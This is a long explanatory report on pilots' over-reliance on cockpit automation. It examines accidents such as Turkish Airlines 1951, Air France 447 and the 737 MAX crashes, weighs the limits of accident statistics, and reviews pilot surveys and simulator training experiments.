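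The left radio altimeter showed a height of −8 feet while the aircraft was still high above the ground. The right one was correct. The autothrottle normally used the left altimeter and switched to the right only if the left one reported a fault, which it had not done. The autothrottle was therefore using data for an aircraft on the runway, while the first officer's autopilot was using the correct height from the right altimeter.

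Just before touchdown, the autothrottle on this type enters a mode labelled RETARD and closes the throttles. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) lists four conditions for this mode: a radio height below 27 feet, flaps extended beyond 12.5 degrees, the autothrottle in a mode that controls speed, and an aircraft that is neither holding a selected altitude nor climbing or descending to one. The false height met the first condition. The crew met the second by extending the flaps and the fourth by leaving 2,000 feet in vertical speed mode.

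They used that mode because they were too high. Air traffic control had turned them towards the runway 5.5 nautical miles from its threshold, but the controllers' rules required at least 6.2 at 2,000 feet. The aircraft met the glide path, the sloping radio beam that leads to the runway, from above instead of below, and had to descend steeply and slow down at the same time. The throttles should have been at idle for that anyway.

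The approach then went as follows, in local time:

- **10:24:09.** The aircraft lines up with the runway. Within about 15 seconds the crew select the steeper descent, RETARD appears on both pilots' displays and the throttles close.
- **10:24:36.** The observer mentions the radio altimeter failure, and the captain confirms it.
- **10:24:46.** The aircraft reaches the glide path at about 1,300 feet, and the autopilot starts to follow it.
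- **10:25:10.** At about 900 feet, one of the pilots sets the flaps for landing. This adds drag, and thrust should normally increase soon afterwards. It stays at idle.
- **10:25:17.** The captain starts the landing checklist late.
- **10:25:23.** At about 750 feet, the speed falls below the selected 144 knots. The autopilot raises the nose to stay on the glide path, and the speed falls further.
- **10:25:47.** At about 460 feet and 107 knots, the stick shaker warns of a stall.

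The first officer immediately pushed the throttles forward. The captain took over the controls at the same moment, which probably interrupted the first officer, and the autothrottle pulled the throttles back to idle. Three seconds after the warning, one of the pilots disconnected the autothrottle, but nobody applied full power for another six seconds. By then the aircraft had stalled at about 350 feet, too low to recover.

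The pilots knew the altimeter was faulty. During the descent they had heard several false warnings about the landing gear, and the captain had remarked on the radio altimeter after one of them. But their manuals and training did not include the fact that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter, even when the right autopilot was in use. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that the pilots could not have been expected to work out the risk from the information they had.

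The pilots could have noticed the falling speed without knowing its cause. In the last 24 seconds before the stick shaker activated, the airspeed dropped by about 1.5 knots per second and the nose rose from about 5 degrees to 10. For the last nine of those seconds, the frame around the speed reading flashed amber. All three pilots missed this. The captain and first officer were working through the checklist, after spending nine seconds on a confusing pair of speedbrake lights. The observer, whose role was to catch what the others missed, was passing a message to the cabin crew.

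For the first 75 seconds of the descent, the crew wanted idle thrust and falling speed. To detect the failure, they had to notice that the throttles had not moved when they should have. The Board compared this with other cases in which a faulty radio altimeter affected the automation. On two flights by the same aircraft in the two days before the accident, the crews disconnected the automation and continued safely. Four other crews, whose cases the Board learned of after the accident, also landed safely. Those four were already on the glide path in a stable approach, when the throttles should not be closed. The comparison suggests that the steep approach made the failure much harder to recognise, though the crews in the other six cases may also have checked their speed more promptly.

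The Board found that the crew failed to monitor the airspeed and pitch and did not carry out the stall recovery correctly. It also criticised them for continuing below 1,000 feet with the checklist incomplete, when the airline's procedures required them to climb away and try again. That rule exists partly to give pilots time to monitor the final approach.

Boeing had considered this kind of failure in 2004, after the autothrottle had closed the throttles on two flights at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It assessed the risk with statistical analysis and simulator tests and decided this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to intervene. After the accident, Boeing told the Board that a checklist has to start from an easily identified alert and that this fault didn't produce one. The Board accepted that a checklist might not be suitable, but thought Boeing should have told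 pilots what a faulty altimeter could do.

Boeing's 2004 assessment depended on how often pilots would catch failures. Crews often caught them and landed safely, as Boeing had assumed, but the crew of Flight 1951 didn't catch theirs in time to prevent the crash.

The crew over-relied on the autothrottle during those last 24 seconds, in that they left the speed to it without checking. The captain and first officer had a clear duty to check, and the cues were in front of them. But the many competing tasks that the investigators documented can explain the lapse without assuming the pilots were unusually trusting or self-satisfied. In the complacency experiments, people with other work to do also missed failures that they caught easily when monitoring was their only task.

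### Air France 447: the automation hands over

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 02:02 UTC, leaving one copilot flying from the right seat and the other monitoring from the left. Eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot tubes. The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, reconstructed the flight after search teams recovered the recorders from the seabed in 2011.

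At 02:10:05, the autopilot and then the autothrust disconnected because the airspeed measurements disagreed. The flight controls changed to alternate law, in which the computers no longer prevent a stall. The right-seat pilot said he had the controls. He corrected a roll to the right with large side-to-side movements and pulled the nose up. Within about 20 seconds, the pitch rose from about 2.5 degrees in the cruise to 11 degrees.

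The monitoring pilot said that they had lost the speeds and the aircraft was in alternate law. He then read out fault messages in a disorganised way. He noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose somewhat, and small corrections could briefly have recovered the situation. The airspeed on the left display was correct again after 29 seconds. About 45 seconds after the disconnection, the pitch was back to a little over 6 degrees and the roll was under control, but the aircraft had climbed above 37,000 feet and lost about 50 knots.

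At 02:10:51, a continuous stall warning started. The flying pilot selected full thrust and pulled the nose up again. Airlines then taught a similar response to stall warnings near the ground, where pilots tried to lose as little height as possible. At high altitude the engines have little extra thrust, so a pilot has to lower the nose. About 15 seconds later all three airspeed displays agreed. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

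Automatic trim made recovery harder. As the pilot held the nose up, it moved the horizontal tailplane from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up over about a minute, and the tailplane stayed there. The crew had lost the automation that would have protected them from the stall, but the trim still followed the pilot's nose-up inputs as the aircraft stalled.

The captain returned at about 02:11:42. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, with its nose up and the air meeting the wings at more than 40 degrees. Within seconds the stall warning, which had sounded for 54 seconds, stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computers treated the angle-of-attack data as invalid. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again. This made it appear that the correct action set off the alarm and the wrong one silenced it. The aircraft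 hit the sea at 02:14:28, and nobody on board survived.

The pilots never mentioned the stall warning, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The flight director, which the crew had not switched off, added to the confusion. Its bars disappeared and reappeared as the speed data changed, and at times they indicated that the pilots should raise the nose. The pilots also had no display of the angle of attack, and the noise and shaking of the stall may have made them think the aircraft was going too fast.

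The BEA described the accident as a succession of six events. First, the measured airspeeds temporarily disagreed. The crew then made control inputs that destabilised the flight path, failed to connect the lost airspeeds with the right procedure, recognised the climb late and corrected it weakly, failed to identify the approaching stall, and failed to diagnose the stall itself.

None of these was a case of pilots leaving a job to automation that could no longer do it. The autopilot's disconnection was obvious, and the pilot took control at once. His colleague was monitoring well enough to see the climb within seconds. Even if the pilots had distrusted the autopilot all night, they would still have had to fly by hand at high altitude, in cloud and turbulence, with unreliable speed readings and contradictory displays.

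Automation may have contributed less directly. Airline pilots rarely fly by hand in the cruise, where the thin air makes an aircraft more sensitive to control movements. An Airbus with its normal protections also lets a pilot pull fully back without stalling, and habits formed with those protections are dangerous in alternate law. Bainbridge's argument about lost skill fits these facts better than complacency does, but this explanation is an inference, because no recording can show how a better-practised crew would have handled the same surprise.

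How Air France had prepared its crews became an issue in court. The captain had practised flying with unreliable airspeed readings in the simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, but he was out of the cockpit when the readings failed. Victims' families argued that the pilots had not been trained for such an emergency at high altitude. According to AVweb, the manufacturer and the airline had recognised problems with the pitot tubes before the crash, and modifications began on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. The European regulator had studied earlier icing events and decided not to make the modifications mandatory.

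On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, reversing their 2023 acquittal. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000. The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Airbus had emphasised erratic behaviour and poor decisions by the crew. Both companies said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026).

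The judgment and BEA's report are hard to reconcile as full accounts of the cause because they had different purposes. BEA set out the actions and events that led to the stall in order to prevent another one, while the court decided who was legally to blame for leaving the crew exposed to it. Neither identified too much trust in the autopilot as the main problem.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302: fighting the trim

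On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea less than 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. In its final report of October 2019, KNKT found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, and that mechanics had fitted it the day before without detecting the error.

The false reading set off the series of alarms that Van Paassen and colleagues traced. The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft took off and continued for most of the flight. When the two pilots' instruments disagreed, the captain asked for the unreliable airspeed procedure, but the first officer had difficulty finding the checklist. The pilots also asked the controller what altitude and speed the radar showed.

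MCAS, the function that trimmed the nose down, could operate only with the flaps retracted. It first activated when the crew retracted the flaps, about two minutes after take-off. It stopped when they extended the flaps again, and resumed when they retracted them about three minutes later.

For most of the next six minutes, the captain used the switch on his control wheel to trim the nose back up. About five seconds after each correction, MCAS trimmed it down again. It activated more than 20 times. The captain's corrections were long enough to keep the aircraft at around 5,000 feet, but he was also dealing with the radio and the false alarms. Shortly before the crash, he handed control to the first officer without telling him how much trimming he had been doing. The first officer made shorter corrections, and the nose-down trim accumulated until pulling on the column could no longer hold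 the nose up.

The crew could feel and see the trim moving and fought it throughout, but they did not correctly diagnose the problem. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and an alert that should have shown that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed was not working on this aircraft. The pilots could have stopped the movements by using two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, as the runaway trim checklist required. But the movements were intermittent and did not look much like the continuous runaway the pilots had learned to expect.

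A different crew had used those switches in the same aircraft the previous evening. They had the same faulty sensor and stick shaker warning, and they landed safely in Jakarta. This shows that pilots could control the failure without knowing about MCAS. But this crew had a third pilot in the cockpit to help, and they let the trim move several times before using the switches. Afterwards the captain reported the disagreeing instruments, but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches, so the next crew took off without knowing about either.

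KNKT listed nine contributing factors. Several concerned the design and approval of MCAS, including its dependence on one sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. Others concerned the sensor's repair and installation and the missing maintenance reports. KNKT also found that the crew did not manage the alarms and workload effectively, and said that weaknesses in their flying and use of procedures had already appeared in training. These findings about the crew describe poor handling of a very difficult emergency and have little to do with over-reliance on automation.

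Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its left angle-of-attack sensor also failed, and MCAS again moved the nose down. By then Boeing had told airlines about the cutout switches, and this crew used them. But the aircraft was already badly out of trim and flying very fast, so the forces on the tail made the manual trim wheel extremely hard to turn. The pilots restored electric power to the trim, and MCAS moved the nose down once more.

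The investigators disagreed about this accident. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributed it to MCAS and the faulty sensor data. The US and French agencies that took part agreed that MCAS was central, but objected that the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. They pointed out that the engines stayed at take-off power, which let the speed build up and made the trim harder to move. The US investigators also thought a bird had probably damaged the sensor, while the Ethiopian report attributed the faulty data to an electrical fault.

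The crew's handling of engine power is the best evidence of over-reliance in either MAX accident. They left the autothrottle on, and engaged the autopilot for about half a minute, while the stick shaker was active. Under the unreliable airspeed checklist, pilots should disconnect both. But the crew had only a few minutes to deal with several alarms and a control column that was becoming hard to hold. They may have forgotten the throttles rather than trusted the autothrottle to manage them.

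### Five of the accidents side by side

The table gives the times between recorded events, so it shows only roughly how long each crew had before the problem became much harder to solve.

| Accident | Fault | Automation's response | Time available | Official finding on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Airlines 006 | One engine lost power | Autopilot held the wings level until it reached its limit | 3 min 40 s, from loss of power to autopilot disconnection | Captain failed to monitor the instruments and over-relied on the autopilot |
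| Sriwijaya Air 182 | Right thrust lever did not move back | Autothrottle pulled the left lever back; autopilot resisted the roll | About 80 s, from the first separation of the levers to autopilot disconnection | Crew did not monitor the levers or flight path; complacency might have contributed |
| Turkish Airlines 1951 | Left radio altimeter read −8 feet | Autothrottle held idle; autopilot kept raising the nose | 24 s, from speed below target to stall warning | Crew failed to monitor airspeed and pitch |
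| Air France 447 | Pitot tubes iced up | Autopilot and autothrust disconnected; stall protection was lost | 46 s, from disconnection to continuous stall warning | Monitoring pilot recognised the climb late; crew never identified the stall |
| Lion Air 610 | Left angle-of-attack sensor read 21° too high | MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down | About 6 min of repeated trimming | Crew noticed the movements but could not manage the alarms and workload |

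## How often does over-reliance cause accidents, and can the records show it?

Nobody has established how often over-reliance causes accidents. Several groups have searched accident and incident records for it, and one of the most thorough found overconfidence in automation in roughly a quarter of the accidents it examined. Researchers can't calculate a risk from that share without also knowing how often pilots over-rely on automation during flights that end safely, which hardly anyone records.

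### Reviews of accidents and incidents

The figure of a quarter comes from the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), the same study that criticised airlines' automation policies. The working group used four main sets of records.

| Records | Number | How the group obtained them |
|---|---|---|
| Accident reports, worldwide | 26 | Accidents since the FAA's 1996 review that concerned flight path systems, with a final report by July 2009 |
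| Major incident reports, worldwide | 20 | The same rules, for events that investigators examined formally but did not class as accidents |
| Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, US | 734 | Keyword search of voluntary reports from 2001 to 2007, then a check for relevance |
| Observed airline flights, worldwide | 9,155 | Combined results from trained observers who watched samples of normal flights |

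Members of the group coded each accident and incident on a form that listed problems with design and training, threats, errors and unsafe aircraft states. They accepted the original investigators' findings without reanalysing the evidence. Pilots were overconfident in a quarter of the accidents, and some of those pilots were also reluctant to intervene. Pilots were out of the loop in more than half of the 26 accidents and made manual handling errors in over 60%. These shares overlap because one accident could fall into several categories.

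A quarter of 26 is only six or seven accidents. Even if the 26 had been a random sample from a much larger number, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 46%. But the group chose accidents for their relevance to its subject, not at random, and it warned that its statistics do not show how common these problems are among all accidents.

More than half of the accidents were coded as involving reduced situation awareness, but the full description of that category also includes a cause, reliance on automation. A coder who used it for a crew that had lost track of their speed would therefore have recorded reliance as the reason, even if the investigators had not shown that.

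Over-reliance is also hard to report when pilots are unaware of it. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, gives figures from the FAA's 1996 study of accident and incident reports. Incorrect settings appeared in 28% of reports, improper use of systems in 15% and lack of mode awareness in only 6%. The FAA team had expected lack of mode awareness to appear more often, and suggested that people find it hard to report what they are not aware of. Similarly, a pilot who stopped checking the airspeed, and never found out that it had been wrong for a minute, would not know to report it.

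Totals also depend on which document the reviewer reads. Gawron lists 26 accidents and incidents involving human-factors problems on the flight deck. Only one description, of a DC-10 in New York in 1984, cites over-reliance, and another mentions possible overconfidence in an Airbus's envelope protection. The entry for China Airlines 006 describes how the autopilot masked the approaching loss of control but omits over-reliance, which the NTSB had named as a contributing factor, so a count based on the list would miss one of the best-supported cases.

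Reviewers may also find similar problems because they use similar categories. Gawron describes a taxonomy of automation problems that Funk, Lyall and Riley published in 1995. Lyall later served on the PARC/CAST group, which based its form partly on earlier work of this kind. Agreement between such reviews is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between teams that developed their categories independently.

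For the UK Civil Aviation Authority's 2004 paper, Wood searched incident reports from 2002 and 2003 for terms such as "autopilot" and "FMS", and interviewed airline trainers, inspectors and human-factors specialists. Some of the reports came from a mandatory scheme, which gives pilots less choice about what to report, although someone still has to notice the event. Wood concluded that there was much evidence that crews were becoming dependent on automation. But he called the study preliminary, and said that delays in getting the incident data had left few analytical findings. Much of the evidence he reviewed came from experiments, including those on complacency and the false engine-fire message, so the paper adds little to what is known about how often over-reliance causes accidents.

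Mosier, who led the experiment with the false fire message, also helped analyze NASA incident reports. Among the cases where the analysts suspected over-reliance, 77% involved a probable lapse of vigilance. Because the figure covers only suspected cases, it doesn't measure how often over-reliance causes incidents. It would be 77% whether the analysts suspected over-reliance in ten of every thousand reports or in five hundred. A lapse of vigilance is also one of the signs that would make an analyst suspect over-reliance.

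In private flying, most of the evidence concerns accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. EASA's *CFIT and Overreliance on Automation* (2024) quotes a finding by the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, a US safety group, that reliance on automation is a precursor to these accidents. According to AVweb, the committee estimates that there are about 40 in a typical year, roughly half of them fatal. It found that automation contributed to accidents by day and night, in good and bad visibility, but AVweb does not report how many. The committee did count the accidents in which pilots flying by visual rules continued into cloud or poor visibility. There were 11 among the 41 accidents in one of its studies, all of them fatal.

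The General Aviation Joint Safety Committee has made these collisions its outreach topic for November 2026. Its guidance for the campaign, *Avoiding Controlled Flight Into Terrain Accidents*, emphasises training for mountain flying and continual assessment of risk, and does not mention over-reliance. It credits technology with dramatically reducing these accidents over 20 years. The same equipment can therefore contribute to some accidents while preventing many more, but investigators can examine only the accidents that happen.

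### Pilot surveys

Surveys can cover ordinary flights that never lead to a report. Hemant Bhana surveyed pilots at a major US airline for a master's thesis on boredom and complacency. AeroSafety World, the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, published some of the results in 2010. He based the questions on more than 560 NASA incident reports that he found by searching for terms including "automation" and "complacency". Between 273 and 276 pilots answered each question, about 4.5% of the airline's pilots.

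| Habit | Did it 86–100% of the time | Did it 0–15% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Check the programmed route against the flight plan or clearance | 89.1% | 0% |
| Monitor the mode during manoeuvres such as starting a descent | 75.7% | 0% |
| Check the mode after an interruption | 20.3% | 12.7% |
| Check on the map that the aircraft is flying to the right waypoint after a change of route | 32.2% | 38.0% |

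Bhana attributed the better habits to clear written procedures. The airline's manual explicitly required the route check but included very little about checking the mode after an interruption. His explanation is plausible, but pilots who know the rule may also report it instead of what they do. The pilots in Sarter and colleagues' eye-tracking study often missed automatic mode changes, so Bhana's pilots may have monitored the mode less consistently than they thought.

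About a quarter of the pilots surveyed said that when they had fallen behind the aircraft with the autopilot on, they switched the automation off to correct the situation no more than 30% of the time. A working autopilot can give a busy pilot time to think, so leaving it on isn't necessarily over-reliance. About 93% were confident or very confident that they could fly by hand in any weather if the automation misbehaved, but the survey did not test whether they could.

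*Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010) also reports the same pilots' written comments. Of 105 responses about automation in general, 33% described the loss of traditional flying skills as a significant issue and about 16% mentioned trust. One pilot admitted to becoming more dependent on automation through flying less by hand, but others saw the problem in their colleagues. A pilot who checked other crews for the airline wrote that most of them did not back up the automation with basic instrument readings. Yet 85.3% of the sample said they flew by hand as much as possible. This contrast could arise if the survey attracted pilots who cared about hand-flying, or if people notice over-reliance more easily in others than in themselves.

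### Asiana 214: one accident, several labels

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 crashed during a visual approach to San Francisco. According to the NTSB's statement of probable cause, which Gawron quotes, the crew mismanaged the descent, and the pilot flying unintentionally deactivated the automatic airspeed control. The crew did not monitor the airspeed adequately, and were slow to abandon the approach after they realised the aircraft was too low and too slow. The NTSB cited no equipment failure in the statement.

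The first contributing factor the NTSB listed was the complexity of the autothrottle and the autopilot flight director, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described inadequately. The NTSB said this made a mode error more likely. The other factors were the crew's non-standard communication about these systems, the flying pilot's inadequate training in visual approaches, the instructor's poor supervision, and fatigue.

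If the crew left the speed to an autothrottle that was no longer controlling it, they over-relied on it in the sense used here. But the statement of probable cause doesn't use the word "over-reliance", so a reviewer who searched for that word would not count the accident, while one who coded the crew's behaviour probably would. A third might classify it as a mode error, since a pilot who wrongly believes that a function is on may be trusting it only as much as would be appropriate if it were on.

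Asking what share of the accident over-reliance caused doesn't help, because when an accident requires several factors, their shares of the cause don't have to add up to 100%. In an invented example, pilots accidentally switch off speed control on one approach in 1,000, and crews fail to notice the falling speed in time in one in 1,000 of those cases, which produces one accident per million approaches. Halving either rate, through simpler autothrottle logic or better monitoring, would halve the accidents. Eliminating either factor would prevent all of them, so both are necessary. Boeing, which designed the logic, and Asiana, which trained the crew, had reasons to emphasise different factors, and counting accidents cannot show which matters more.

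Hindsight makes over-reliance look more obvious than it was at the time. After a crash caused by low speed, everyone knows the crew should have been watching the airspeed, but during the approach it was one of several things that needed their attention. Hindsight can also make common decisions look exceptional. The Dutch Safety Board criticised the crew of Turkish Airlines 1951 for continuing an approach that their airline's rules required them to abandon. But on the flights observed for the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, crews abandoned only 3% of approaches that were not properly stabilised. They landed safely from the other 97%, although in 10% of cases they exceeded a limit, for example by landing slightly long.

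### Failures that crews caught

The records leave out most cases in which a pilot checked the automation and prevented an accident. Three incidents and accidents in Gawron's list show how much this omission can matter. All involved an Airbus A320, on which pilots could set a descent by either its angle or its vertical speed.

- **Gatwick, 1988.** The crew planned a three-degree descent, but the aircraft was in vertical speed mode and almost landed three miles short.
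- **San Diego, 1990.** A pilot set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees. The crew caught the error, but only after the aircraft had gone well below the intended path.
- **Strasbourg, 1992.** The evidence suggested that the crew had selected 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees. The aircraft crashed, with fatalities.

A review of fatal accidents would include only Strasbourg and could not show how often crews notice this error. Even the two incidents are listed only because the aircraft came close to disaster. A pilot who spots the wrong number within two seconds and corrects it is unlikely to file a report.

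Major incidents are a partial remedy, because investigators examine them in detail even though the crew avoided an accident. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that equipment malfunctions were a threat in more than half of the major incidents it reviewed but a factor in only 15% of the accidents. In one such incident in 2005, a Malaysia Airlines 777 near Perth used data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty, and the aircraft's documentation contained no specific instructions for the upset that followed. Crews can also make an accident less severe. When both engines of a British Airways 777 lost power close to the ground in 2008, the pilots kept the aircraft under control, so it hit the ground with its wings level.

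Automation can also make an accident less severe, and a record that counted only harmful reliance would leave out such cases. In January 2009, a US Airways A320 hit a flock of birds, lost thrust in both engines and ditched in the Hudson River. The NTSB found that the aircraft's protection against a high angle of attack had helped.

The working group wanted to study what pilots do well, but found very few sources. Investigators of major incidents usually focus on what went wrong and rarely describe in detail how the crew recovered. The observed flights were more useful, because observers recorded both good and bad performance. They found that pilots avoided mode confusion largely by anticipating what the automation would do and by briefing each other beyond what procedures required. Correct callouts and cross-checks did not completely prevent it.

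Counting minor incidents instead of accidents doesn't solve the problem either, because the number of reports of an error can be a poor guide to how many accidents it will cause. For example, a controller watching radar may catch an aircraft that drifts off course, but different safeguards apply to one that flies too slowly. Safety specialists often picture accidents as the tip of an iceberg, with many similar incidents underneath, but the group's data did not support using that idea to predict particular kinds of accident.

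### Why a large share need not mean a large risk

Almost every airline flight uses some automation (suppose it is 99%), so almost every accident will involve it, whether or not automation makes flying more dangerous.

| | Flights | Accidents | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| With automation | 9,900,000 | 18 | 1.8 |
| Without automation | 100,000 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 20 | 2 |

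Suppose crews use automation on 99% of flights, and 18 of 20 accidents (90%) involve it. Flights with automation would then have an accident rate 11 times lower than flights without it. This would not prove that automation made them safer, because crews may fly without it when equipment has already failed, and the two accidents without automation are too few for a reliable rate. But the share of accidents that involve automation can't show how risky it is unless it is compared with the share of flights that use it.

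If investigators found over-reliance in 25% of accidents, its connection with risk would still depend on how common it is on all flights.

| Share of all flights with over-reliance | Accident rate compared with other flights |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3 times as high |
| 25% | The same |
| 50% | One-third as high |

In the first row, over-reliance is five times as common in accidents as on flights in general (25% against 5%), and its absence is 0.79 times as common (75% against 95%). Dividing 5 by 0.79 gives 6.3. The last row probably doesn't describe over-reliance, but accident reports alone cannot rule it out.

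Researchers also have to count factors the same way in accidents and normal flights. Observers noted malfunctions as a threat on 20% of normal flights, while investigators named them as a factor in 15% of the accidents studied by the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group. The share is probably lower for accidents because observers record faults that turn out not to matter, while investigators list only those that contributed to the accident. Researchers who ignored this difference would conclude that an aircraft with a malfunction is about 30% less likely to crash than one without.

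Observed flights are still the best available source for the missing comparison, because an observer can record that a pilot didn't check a mode change even if nothing went wrong. A useful study would apply the same definition of over-reliance to those flights and to accidents. It would still miss pilots who looked at the display without taking it in, and crews may check more carefully than usual when they are being observed.

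## What helps pilots notice a failure and take over?

In a simulator, researchers can give many pilots the same instrument failure and see who notices it, who recovers and what those pilots do differently. Most of these experiments are small, but they include pilots who handled the failure successfully, whom accident reports usually leave out.

### How airline pilots cope in simulators

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. They flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (climbing away instead of landing) with different combinations of automation. A second pilot did routine jobs on request but gave no advice, so the results describe individuals rather than crews.

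The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well. On the arrival, they were off by more than 10 knots on 15% of their assigned speeds when flying by hand from basic instruments and on 8% when using the autopilot, but the type of automation had no significant effect. Yet only two of the 16 pilots said they practised at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

Pilots had more trouble when they mixed manual and automatic flight. On the missed approach, they failed to meet 38% of assigned speeds when they steered by hand with the flight director and autothrottle on, but only 6% when they did everything by hand. The researchers saw a similar but weaker pattern on the arrival, which led them to suspect that pilots did not fully understand how the autothrottle behaves without the autopilot.

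The thinking skills needed for manual flight had declined more. When pilots had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight management system, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after it. Nearly all of them could still tune and follow a beacon, but they made mistakes in keeping track of where they were and what they had to do next.

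The researchers then introduced three instrument faults, after secretly switching off the alerts for them. The altimeter lagged and the heading indicator was wrong, but in both cases other instruments were correct. For the third fault, they blocked the pitot-static system, so every airspeed display was wrong in the same way.

| What the pilots did | Altimeter | Heading indicator | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
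| Remarked that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 75% | 38% | 94% |
| Worked out what had failed | 81% | 56% | 94% |

Almost every pilot noticed a problem, but many did not compare instruments. All five who didn't check another altimeter strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude. The airspeed fault was harder because pilots had no correct airspeed to find, and 15 of the 16 followed the false reading until the stick shaker warned of a stall. Fourteen then lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had no more than two stall warnings before they solved the problem, while the others had four to 13.

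About every two minutes during the session, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time when they flew by hand from basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more had more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (a correlation of 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who habitually stop following the flight lose the skill of interpreting unusual instrument indications. The sample was small (16 pilots), and the correlation could also mean that weaker pilots are more easily distracted.

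Seven of the pilots had at least sometimes practised handling puzzling indications in their airline's recurrent training, but they did no better than the rest. An earlier experiment by the same group suggests a reason. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots three events from the standard training programme: a stall, low-level wind shear and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded appropriately and in much the same way when the events were presented as they are in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same events came unexpectedly. They had practised the responses many times, but had rarely had to recognise the event and choose a response themselves.

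Recent practice doesn't fully protect pilots from the effects of surprise. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017), 20 airline pilots practised recovering from a stall and then did so again in the simulator. They followed the procedure less well when the stall surprised them than when they expected it.

Experience of unusual situations may help. In an Airbus A320 simulator, airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to unreliable airspeed, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Managing the Unexpected*. But that study had only 16 pilots, and test pilots differ from airline pilots in selection as well as training.

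A second pilot is the oldest safeguard. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure*, examined the value of a second pilot during an airspeed failure in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. The test was part of a larger NASA experiment in which 18 airline crews faced six kinds of failure, with two pilots, a reduced crew or one pilot at the controls. NASA's overview reported that pilots overcame the failures in every arrangement, but those flying alone had a significantly higher workload and rated safety and their own performance significantly lower.

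The airspeed failure remained difficult even with a second pilot. *Impact of Advanced Synoptics and Simplified Checklists during Aircraft Systems Failures*, a later paper by Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, cites the experiment as evidence that airline pilots still find airspeed failures very confusing. The case for two pilots therefore rests more on sharing the work of flying and troubleshooting than on proof that two people diagnose a false reading better than one.

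### Training with failures and surprises

The complacency experiments suggest that letting people see the automation fail during training could make them less complacent. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tried this with 24 people supervising a simulated process plant. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Some participants only heard that the aid could be wrong, while the others also saw it misdiagnose faults during training.

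The researchers knew which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis, so they could measure complacency directly as the share of those readings that people didn't open. This addresses much of Moray's objection that a missed failure alone doesn't prove complacency. People who had experienced failures checked significantly more of the readings, though not all. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it tended to have checked less.

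There is experimental evidence that exposing people to failures makes them check more, but not yet that it helps airline crews catch more failures. The participants were not pilots, and they were tested soon after the training. Trainees must also find out about the failures, which participants in the 1993 complacency experiment often did not. An instructor who inserts a false reading into a simulator session should tell the crew about it afterwards if they don't notice it. Such training takes simulator time, and pilots will spend longer on later flights verifying information that is nearly always right.

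Landman (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, tested a less expensive change, making practice failures less predictable. Twenty airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures for about half an hour in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers. Both failures make the aircraft hard to keep straight when one engine produces more thrust than the other. Ten pilots knew in advance what would fail and practised each failure in a block of similar runs. The other ten faced the failures in mixed order, with different timing and wind, and the instructor explained each one only after the first attempt.

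Both groups then took off from an unfamiliar airport. The right engine gradually lost most of its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the other eight in the predictable group lost control in the air. At low speed, extra power on the good engine can roll an aircraft faster than the controls can correct. Three pilots in the predictable group added power as they were losing control. The unpredictable group had learned to use less power as they slowed down.

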